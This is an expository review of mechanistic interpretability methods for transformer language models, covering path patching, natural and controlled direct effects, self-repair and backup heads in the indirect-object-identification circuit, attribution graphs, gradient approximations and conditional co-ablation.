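Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe path patching as four runs of the model. When the clean prompt is the starting point, the runs are:

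1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted one. Freeze all later components at their clean outputs, except the receivers, which recompute. Store the receivers' new values.
4. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender back to normal and only the receivers set to the values from run 3. Let everything after them respond, and record the logit difference.

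The first two runs can be reused for every sender, so each further test takes two runs. The result measures only the direct effect of the sender on the receiver, but the total effect from the receiver onwards, including any self-repair. If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it.

A receiver can be part of a head, such as its queries. A head computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each earlier token to determine where to attend, and then copies the values. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first found the name movers and negative name movers, then found the S-inhibition heads by patching only into the name movers' queries.

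Because the residual stream is a sum, there is a shortcut for run 3. *Observable Propagation* (2023) computes the receiver's new input directly:

new input = clean input − sender's clean output + sender's corrupted output

One method freezes everything between the sender and the receiver, including the MLP layers. Wang et al. and Merullo et al. freeze only the attention heads, so they count a route through an MLP layer as direct. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference and a later MLP layer responds by removing 0.4, the head's direct effect is 1 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. Papers call both of these "the direct effect", so readers have to check the methods section to see which one was measured.

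Merullo and colleagues repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium and found much the same circuit, with one exception. Head L19H1 lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, but it attends to the repeated name, so it helps the right answer. Patching into its queries showed that they depend on a mostly different set of heads from the ones that influence the other name movers. Ablating those earlier heads would have shown only their combined effect on the answer.

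### Changing one connection

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives a general statistical description of this kind of experiment. It defines an edge intervention as one that sends different values of a variable to the different variables that depend on it. The paper's example is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, smoking this cigarette affects the heart as not smoking would, but has all the other effects of smoking. Noising and denoising are also edge interventions if the prompt is the treatment, because the patched head receives one prompt and the rest of the model receives the other.

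Path patching from one head to another goes a step further, since it changes the prompt only along a route of several connections. The resulting quantity is a path-specific effect. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to calculate one by giving each path its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

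G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. We can number the copies:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. If x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the clean output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing only x₃ to 0 gives 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, so the path through both layers has an effect of 8. Changing only x₁ to 0 gives 10, so f₀ adds 2 directly to the output. Changing both is the same as noising f₀ and lowers the output by 10, to 2.

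When only x₃ changes, f₀ has to output 0 for f₁ and 2 for the final sum. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call such a variable a recanting witness because it has to pass different values along different paths, like a witness who changes their story. A recanting witness lies on a path whose effect we want to measure and also affects the outcome through a path we want to leave unchanged.

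In medicine, a recanting witness makes the effect impossible to estimate. Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without it. We would then have to use each patient's pneumonia status with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and their status without AZT for its effect on the prescription.

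Even unlimited experiments would not reveal how whether a patient gets pneumonia with AZT relates to whether the same patient would get it without AZT. Suppose, in an example adapted from Avin and colleagues' proof, that two thirds of patients get pneumonia with AZT and one third get it without. In one population, a third of patients would get pneumonia either way, a third only with AZT, and a third never. In another, two thirds would get it only with AZT and a third only without it. Every trial would give the same results in both populations, but the path-specific effect can differ. Avin and colleagues prove that, when the variables share no hidden causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness.

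Recanting witnesses don't cause this difficulty in a neural network, however many there are, because the researcher can store both of the component's outputs and send one to the receiver and the other to everything else. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention that someone might be able to construct such conflicting responses for logic gates in a digital circuit, and a transformer with fixed weights is the same kind of case.

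Holding later components fixed makes it possible to test an explanation path by path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer model with only attention heads. The account includes a small set of paths into the model's two induction heads. They kept the original text on those paths, fed unrelated text to every other path into these heads, and compared the model's loss on each token with its normal loss. On a scale where 0 per cent means that the explanation does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, the standard account scored 28.2 per cent. Adding paths in which first-layer heads attend to the current token raised the score to 48.6 per cent. The standard mechanism is therefore real but accounts for less than half of what these heads do on ordinary text, by a demanding measure that counts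 both increases and decreases in loss as errors.

### Clean values, averages and zeros

The value at which the experimenter freezes the later components determines which direct effect of the sender (the treatment) the experiment measures. Freezing them at their clean outputs gives a natural direct effect. Freezing them at zero or at an average, both before and after the sender is changed, gives a controlled direct effect.

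The choice between freezing components at their clean or average values doesn't change the measured effect if we freeze every later component and the normalisation factor, but it matters if any of these recomputes. Suppose ablating a head reduces its output c from 1 to 0. A later head outputs b, which is 2 in the clean run and 1.5 on average. A neuron after both heads outputs c + b − 2, or zero if that is negative, and the logit is the sum of all three outputs. We freeze b and let the neuron respond.

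| Value at which b is frozen | Neuron before | Neuron after | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 (average) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row gives a natural direct effect, with b as the mediator and the neuron as part of the direct route, and the other two rows give controlled direct effects. When b is held at zero, the neuron is already inactive before we intervene on the first head, so the experiment misses the part of the head's influence that goes through the neuron. If we also froze the neuron, the logit would fall by 1 in every row.

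Softmax, which turns a head's comparison scores into attention weights, has the same consequence. The weights must add up to 1, so the effect of raising one score depends on the others. Normalisation also has this consequence. Freezing many components at zero usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the same change to the sender has a larger effect on the logits.

Most experiments freeze only some of the later components. If the frozen values come from the clean run, the result is still a natural direct effect, but only with respect to the frozen components. For example, Wang and colleagues' version measures the part of a head's effect that doesn't pass through other heads.

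### Copy suppression in L10H7

When a name mover is removed, L10H7 has less to suppress. The evidence for this comes from *Copy Suppression*, in which McDougall and colleagues examined the head's direct path to the logits separately from its effects on later components. They ablated different paths from L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that the direct path accounted for most of the head's effect on the model's loss, so they could concentrate on what the head writes to the output.

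They then deleted everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own score, and they replaced the output from all other tokens with averages. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal and compared this with the movement after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The reduced head preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect. This figure covers only the direct path, and the experiment doesn't explain when L10H7 suppresses a token strongly or weakly.

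Freezing also revealed that one suppression head backs up another. L11H10, in the next layer, suppresses tokens as L10H7 does. It suppresses a token less when L10H7 has already done so, because the model no longer predicts that token as strongly, and more when L10H7 is missing. McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7's indirect paths but left its direct path intact, so the two heads together suppressed the token too much. This increased the loss about twice as much as when they also left the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 intact. That connection therefore accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss, although it made surprisingly little difference to how far the predictions as a whole moved.

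For the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured each later head's share of the self-repair, defined as the rise in that head's contribution to the logit difference divided by the total rise. L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied 39 per cent, and other heads supplied the rest. It is reasonable to attribute the 39 per cent to copy suppression because these two heads depend on the name movers for nearly all their activity in this task.

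McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to the prediction of "Mary". They removed the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the change in the name movers' output, then passed the result to the later heads' queries with the normalisation factor frozen. This made little difference to most backup heads, so something else in the name movers' output must control them, which the study doesn't identify. Even the negative heads depend only partly on the "Mary" direction.

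### Preventing repair in larger models

Engineers damage a model's components on purpose when they compress it, either by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation) or by removing parts (pruning). Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how well models of different sizes absorb this damage on the IOI task. They ablated retrieval heads, their term for heads that find the right name and raise its logit, and accounted for the result like this:

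harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is what the ablated heads contributed directly. Release is the change in the contribution of copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit. Backup is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the last term covers the final normalisation. Subtracting only the deficit from the clean logit difference gives a no-response baseline, the logit difference the model would have if all later components were frozen.

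In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads left the output 0.97 logits above this baseline. Release accounted for 0.32 of that, backup for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. As the researchers removed more heads, backup soon became at least twice as large as release, because release could not exceed the copy-suppression heads' original 0.41 logits of suppression.

In the more revealing experiment, Gupta and colleagues chose ablations that caused a deficit of about 0.8 logits in each of six Pythia models. They repeated the ablations with the backup heads frozen at their clean outputs at the last token, and again with two copy-suppression heads frozen as well. The backup heads were the smallest set of heads that covered 90 per cent of the positive response on a separate group of prompts. A negative number in the table means the model did better after the ablation than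 before.

| Model | Deficit | Harm, all free | Harm, backup frozen | Harm, both frozen | Backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 | 9 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 | 32 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 | 34 |

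The three smaller models repaired the whole deficit, and the three larger ones repaired less than half of it. But the larger models' backup heads still worked. In the 12B model, the net response of all the remaining attention heads offset only 0.07 logits of the harm, yet freezing 34 of them increased the harm by 0.30 logits. In the 2.8B model, the net response offset 0.09 logits, and freezing 19 heads increased the harm by 0.84.

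Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses of different heads may partly cancel in these models, but leave testing this to future work. Freezing also removes any effects the selected heads would have had on later components, and these effects are not counted as theirs in the net response. Gupta and colleagues picked these heads for helping, so some harm from freezing them is expected, but the harm is surprisingly large.

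Results from the 1B model show why a list of changed contributions can mislead. After the ablation, the net response of the remaining attention heads was 1.11 logits. A single backup head had supplied nearly all of the positive response on the selection prompts, but freezing it reduced the net response by only 0.10. Also freezing the two copy-suppression heads reduced it by another 0.94 and eliminated the repair, although their contribution had barely changed when nothing was frozen. Most likely, the two kinds of head compensate for each other, and the copy-suppression heads suppress less only when the backup head can't restore the prediction. From the run with nothing frozen alone, we would have credited the backup head with the repair and missed the copy-suppression heads' role.

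A different intervention, which Gupta and colleagues call a path cut, distinguishes the two kinds of head. This edge intervention removes the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still receives it. When Gupta and colleagues made this cut, the copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieval heads. The backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less, even though they had contributed more after a full ablation. They therefore seem to respond to some wider change in the model, not to the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads.

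This result fits poorly with the account of backup heads in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues inferred from the weights that the name movers' output directly reduces the backup heads' attention to names. If so, cutting that input should have activated the backup heads. The two studies used different models and methods, so both findings could be right. Running the path cut on GPT-2 small would be worthwhile.

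It is uncertain why larger models repair less. In the 410M model, the copy-suppression heads lower the clean logit difference by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model can recover less by reducing suppression. Gupta and colleagues also converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. In the four smaller models, the logit difference between the right and wrong names peaked partway through and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the end. They hypothesise that smaller models overshoot and need later suppression to correct this. However, the overshoot disappears if we compare the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

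They also counted exactly two copy-suppression heads at every model size, although a 12B model has far more heads than a 410M one. If suppression is spread across more heads in the larger model, some of the repair from reduced suppression would be counted as backup. This would change the split between the two, but not the total repair.

The decomposition also covers other model families, though without the freezing experiments. In OPT, the share of a 0.5-logit deficit that remained after release rose with model size. It slightly exceeded 100 per cent at 6.7B, so the suppressors in that model slightly increased the deficit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same three terms account for the difference between the baseline and the output.

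Compressing the heads gave results similar to ablating them. Gupta and colleagues stored each weight in the retrieval heads with only 4 bits, which degrades the heads without silencing them. The fraction of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, and from 0.41 in the smallest OPT model to 0.98 in the largest. Intermediate Pythia sizes did not follow the trend exactly, and all these results come from IOI prompts built from templates.

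### Attribution graphs

Path patching needs a separate experiment for each connection, which is impractical for a model with millions of possible connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which calculate all the connections on one prompt at once. The basic unit of these graphs is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that ideally stands for one recognisable concept. The researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers that is made of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

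For a given prompt, one method freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. It also adds a correction wherever a substitute component's output differs from the original's. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the corrections. The strength of a connection between two features is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. In this report's terms, it is a natural direct effect on the later feature's input, with everything in between frozen at its clean value.

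This makes the graph an exact description of the frozen substitute, but the graph cannot explain why a head attended where it did. For an IOI prompt, it could show that information about "Mary" flowed to the last token, but it would omit the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' attention.

To check a graph, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model, let later layers recompute, and see whether the later features change as the graph predicts. The graph gives direct effects with attention frozen, while the check includes every later response. Agreement is good evidence for a connection because the prediction could have failed under these conditions. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the connection might be wrong, or it might be right and later features might have compensated for the change.

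### Gradients and cancelling effects

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend attribution patching as a fast, gradient-based approximation to patching for large models. It multiplies the change in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in that activation. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each of them.

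Because nothing is frozen, the gradient includes later components' responses, which can hide a component's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and later components respond with −0.95. Its total effect is 0.05, which looks negligible. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the gradient overstates the response by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.0 − 1.045, or −0.045.

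Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction in AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then average the absolute values. If a head's effect cancels because of what happens in layer 10, blocking layer 10 will reveal it. Blocking a layer amounts to freezing it, since the layer cannot respond. The extra backward passes require more compute, and taking absolute values removes the sign, so we can no longer tell from the score whether the head helps or harms the answer.

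AtP\* also corrects an error caused by attention. If a head gives a token 99 per cent of its attention, a slight change in the score barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change could still move the attention elsewhere. AtP\* therefore recalculates the attention weights with the patched queries and keys instead of relying on the gradient at that step.

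Compensation can also happen within a single head. Suppose that two tokens carry the same useful information and that a head divides its attention equally between them. If one token's score is lowered, the softmax shifts the lost attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Neither token's score will then appear to matter, whether measured by ablation or by gradients. *GIM* (Edin et al., 2025) describes this form of self-repair and corrects for it by calculating the gradient as though attention were spread more evenly. Other tokens, which lack the information, then receive some of the weight, so lowering one of the two useful scores has a measurable effect. GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed in the backward pass.

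These corrections help find components that compensation conceals, but they move the score away from what ordinary patching measures. Blocking a layer can give a head a high AtP\* score even if patching that head in the real model has almost no effect.

### What a frozen run leaves out

Nobody uses a model with frozen components. If we had only the run with both groups of heads frozen, we would expect the ablation in Pythia-410M to worsen performance by 0.73 logits. Performance actually improved by 0.07 logits with nothing frozen, which we could learn only from a run in which later components were free to respond. The measure of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda use also requires a run of this kind.

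Freezing can also put the model in an unnatural state, because the frozen components keep producing outputs suited to a signal that is no longer there. In Pythia-2.8B, the harm with both groups frozen was 1.77 logits, about twice the 0.89 logits that the ablated heads contributed directly. The unfrozen components still responded to the ablation, while the components that would have offset the damage were frozen. The 1.77 figure is correct for that artificial arrangement, but the harm from ablating the same heads with nothing frozen was 0.48 logits.

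## Experiments that remove several components together

Freezing a backup head shows how much its response matters, but the experimenter has to know which head to freeze. Removing heads one at a time often fails to identify it, because a backup may do almost nothing while the heads it can replace are still working. So researchers remove several heads together and compare the drop in performance with the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. Gong and colleagues did this for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, on IOI prompts where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

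| Heads removed | Sum of single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone worsens the model's performance by about 0.3. Removing both worsens it by almost twice the sum of the two separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size, the combined effect is about the sum of the separate effects.

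### Idle backups and irrelevant heads

Gong and colleagues proved that an idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head if we study heads one at a time in the intact model. Their proof constructs a case in which this happens. Let q be 1 while the primary heads (such as the name movers) are present and 0 once they are gone. A backup head b and an irrelevant head n both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The right answer's score is

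score = q + (1 − q)·b

While q is 1, the score is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b changes nothing. Ablating n changes nothing either, because n isn't in the formula. The gradient is zero for both heads, and their activations are equal. Any ranking based on activations, gradients and single ablations must therefore rank them equally. Once the primary heads are removed, the score equals b, so ablating b lowers the score by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

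The proof assumes a perfectly idle backup and covers only those three kinds of evidence. Real backups do some work in the intact model, and they can be identified by their attention. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the last token to the right name, without removing anything. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 96 per cent of the time. This only works if we already know what a name mover looks like. Denoising also avoids the problem, because the name movers do not support "Mary" on a corrupted prompt that doesn't contain her name. That helps explain why seven of the eight backups were among the top 26 heads by denoising score.

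### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing all three name movers and then repeating their path patching from each remaining head to the logits. The discovery exposed a weakness in faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, which removes everything outside the circuit and checks whether the circuit still performs the task. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one, either would pass alone, so the test can't detect that an explanation has left out the other.

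Their own results show the same weakness. With everything outside the 26-head circuit removed, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. A simpler circuit without any backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored better on this measure despite leaving out more heads.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, completeness. It removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the whole model M, and compares the average logit differences F:

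incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every subset K of its components. If the circuit C lacks the backups and K is the three name movers, the score is high, because the full model can still do the task without K but C can't.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them: random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and subsets built up one head at a time to make the score as high as possible. The 26-head circuit did well on random subsets and whole groups, but the simpler circuit did not. Both did about equally badly on the subsets built one head at a time, where the 26-head circuit's score reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The best-studied circuit in a language model is therefore still incomplete by its discoverers' own test. The high-scoring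 subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues left the reason for their high scores to future work.

### Why automatic searches drop backups

Methods that search for circuits automatically usually look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output, which gives them a reason to discard backups. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with two heads that each output 1. Let x be the sum of their outputs, and let ReLU be the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two simple formulas then produce an AND gate and an OR gate:

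AND = ReLU(x − 1)  and  OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Both gates output 1 when both heads are working. Removing one head lowers the AND gate's output to 0 but leaves the OR gate's at 1. A noising search that tests one head at a time will therefore discard the first head it tests in the OR gate, because the output doesn't change. It will keep the second, because removing both brings the output to 0. The search order decides which head ends up in the circuit. A gradient method finds neither head, because the OR gate's output is flat when x is 2.

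Chen and colleagues derive a general rule for gates connected directly to the output. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output contains every input to each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every input to each OR and ADDER gate, but only one input to each AND gate.

To recover all the inputs, they scored each connection by noising and denoising together. In GPT-2 small, removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, on all three tasks they tried. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. With EdgePruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, two 1,000-connection IOI circuits found by noising alone differed by about 90 more connections than two found by the combined search.

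The combined search did not make circuits significantly better at reproducing the model's output, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This result is expected under their rule, because one input to an OR gate is enough to keep the gate's output unchanged.

### Conditional co-ablation

If researchers already know some of the heads that do a job, they can ask which others matter more once those heads are gone. Gong and colleagues call their method for this conditional co-ablation. Let S be the known set and u a candidate head. The method runs the model intact, without u, without S, and without both. Writing z for the logits of the whole vocabulary, the effect of u is

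δ(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)

while S is present, and

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

once S is gone. The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

A head that matters equally in both situations scores zero, however important it is.

The size E is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4, and removing a head lowers only Mary's logit, by 1. The weighted average drop is 0.6, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If both logits fell equally, the probabilities would not change and the variance would be zero. Researchers can calculate E without knowing the right answer. But E doesn't measure the direction of the change, so a head that does more harm after the removal can score as highly as one that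 helps more.

The change in a head's effect has an exact decomposition. If S consists of two heads, s and t, then

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

The interaction I(u, s) is the effect of removing u and s together minus their two separate effects. I(u, s, t) is the effect of removing all three heads together minus their three separate effects and three pair interactions. With more heads in S, the sum also includes the interaction for every larger group that contains u.

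Larger groups of components can interact even when no pair does. Suppose any one of u, s and t is enough to maintain performance. Removing one or two of them then has no effect, so every pair interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers performance by 1, so the three-way interaction is 1. Testing pairs would miss this interaction, but removing u after s and t would detect it. This method gives only the sum of the interactions, though, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

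### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as S, set them to zero, and ranked the other 141 heads on 96 IOI prompts. They judged each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
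| Best gradient-based score from the intact model, a version of AtP\* | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the AtP\* score after the name movers are gone | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Rise in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two situations, since AtP\* does almost as well when used this way. Replacing E with a plain sum of squared logit changes still gives 0.905. The rise in direct contribution does best, but it is close to the measure that Wang and colleagues used to pick the backups, and it requires knowing the right and wrong names. The gradient-based scores also miss some of the information in the intact model, since ranking its heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with the size of the name movers' output gives 0.93.

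Despite the AUC of 0.941, the top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 include about six. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be backups that the original list missed. Gong and colleagues drew up a second list from attention patterns, copying tests and direct contributions, all measured in the intact model. It contained three of the documented backups and two new heads, L11H1 and L11H6. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

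Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking reflects only how badly the first removal disturbed the model. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the output change, and depth. With these sets as S, the AUC averaged only 0.40, so the backups are specific to the name movers, or at least to heads that do similar work.

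### How much of the repair the backups supply

Direct logit attribution shows where the support for the right name comes from before and after the removal.

| | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the model's logit difference, because the embeddings and MLP layers contribute too. Removing the name movers reduces their contribution by 2.52, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28. The documented backup heads contribute 1.11 more and the other heads 1.16 more, so the backups supply only about half of the heads' response. The other heads include the two negative name movers, and the work on copy suppression gives a reason to expect that much of the other half comes from them.

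After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues also froze the backups at their intact outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response affects the answer. The freeze undid a rise of 1.11, so the rest of the model probably compensated for about half of it as well.

Freezing is less useful for identifying the backup heads. Freezing the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90, while freezing eight random heads caused 0.27 on average, with wide variation. But freezing the top eight by AtP\* caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup.

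A version of the completeness test has the same limitation. A circuit can match the model's response to one removal without containing the right heads. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both a circuit and the full model, and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced this gap to 0.24, below the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit. But the gap shrank to 0.18 when they instead added the top eight heads ranked only by their effect after the removal, and just one of those eight is a documented backup.

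### Weaker results beyond the name movers

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested the method differently elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed one group of heads at a time (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads), then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. They used three kinds of prompt for each group. The rank correlation between this contribution and the conditional co-ablation score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but averaged only 0.123, with 0.204 for name movers and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. The method predicts repair better than chance, but not well enough to identify individual heads confidently.

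They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by a ranking method, then divided the damage by the damage from removing ten random heads. Averaged over six model families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation, 4.20 for single ablation and 6.86 for AtP\* applied to the intact model. Single ablation did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a ratio of 22.46, which accounts for much of the average.

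Any set of heads scores well on this test if removing it does a lot of damage. Gong and colleagues reject that standard for IOI, because removing heads unrelated to the backups can hurt performance more than removing the backups does. The results show that the chosen heads matter for repeated sequences, but they are weak evidence that those heads back up the first four.

### Interactions between groups of heads

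Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived a similar decomposition for noising several components at once. The loss from noising a set is the sum of the single noising scores plus an interaction for every group of two or more components in the set. For a pair, the cross-interaction is

X(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

Cross-interaction compares a head's effect with and without another head. It is positive if each head matters more once the other is gone, as we would expect of backups. Mediated interaction instead compares a head's effect on two prompts, and backup makes it negative.

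In the greater-than task, noising MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the model's score by 0.374, and noising MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Noising both lowers it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.216 (the cross-interaction). The earlier circuit analysis of this task had not tested groups of components, so it could not detect this interaction.

Components that work in series have negative cross-interactions. In the IOI circuit, noising L5H5 lowers the task metric by 1.08 and noising L8H6 lowers it by 1.21, but noising both lowers it by only about 1.79, because part of L5H5's signal passes through L8H6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads in the circuit.

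The effects of the negative name movers depend on which other heads are present. Noising L10H7, one of the negative name movers, raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without L8H6. Without the three name movers, noising L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 0.27, which means the head then helps the answer instead of harming it.

Cross-interactions also affect the scores researchers give to whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the IOI circuit, the heads outside it, and all the heads together, using prompts with three unrelated names.

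| Heads noised | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The circuit and the heads outside it have a cross-interaction of −2.52, large enough to reverse the effect of the outside heads. Noising the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also noised, because without the circuit these heads push the model towards the wrong name.

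A faithfulness test measures only the 1.44, so it shows what the outside heads do while the circuit is working. This number depends on the procedure. Wang and colleagues got 0.46 for the same circuit by replacing head outputs with their averages and preserving each circuit head only at selected tokens.

The result also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' use of the damage from removing a circuit as a measure of its completeness. If damage is measured by the logit difference, the 26-head circuit would count as more complete than a circuit containing every head in the model. Chen and colleagues instead measured accuracy and the change in the whole output distribution, which may not show this anomaly.

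### Which backups respond to the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for individual backup heads seem to contradict the usual account. The table shows how much noising each backup head lowers the logit difference, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers already noised. A negative number means that noising the head raises the logit difference.

| Backup head | Name movers present | Name movers noised |
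|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Wang and colleagues found that heads L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 were the most similar to name movers. Three of these four barely change, and the largest increases are in two other heads, L10H2 and L11H2.

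L9H0 and L9H7 could not have responded to the removal of the name movers. Both heads are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so the removal does not change their outputs. Wang and colleagues included them because they influenced the logits after the removal, a criterion that does not require their influence to have grown.

L10H10 is harder to explain because its direct contribution rose by about 0.8 when L9H9 was set to zero in the opening example, but its effect here stays at about 0.1. Wang and colleagues measured each backup's direct effect with other heads frozen, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of noising it, so layer 11 and the MLP in layer 10 could make up for its loss. A head could therefore contribute much more than before even though removing it has no larger effect than before.

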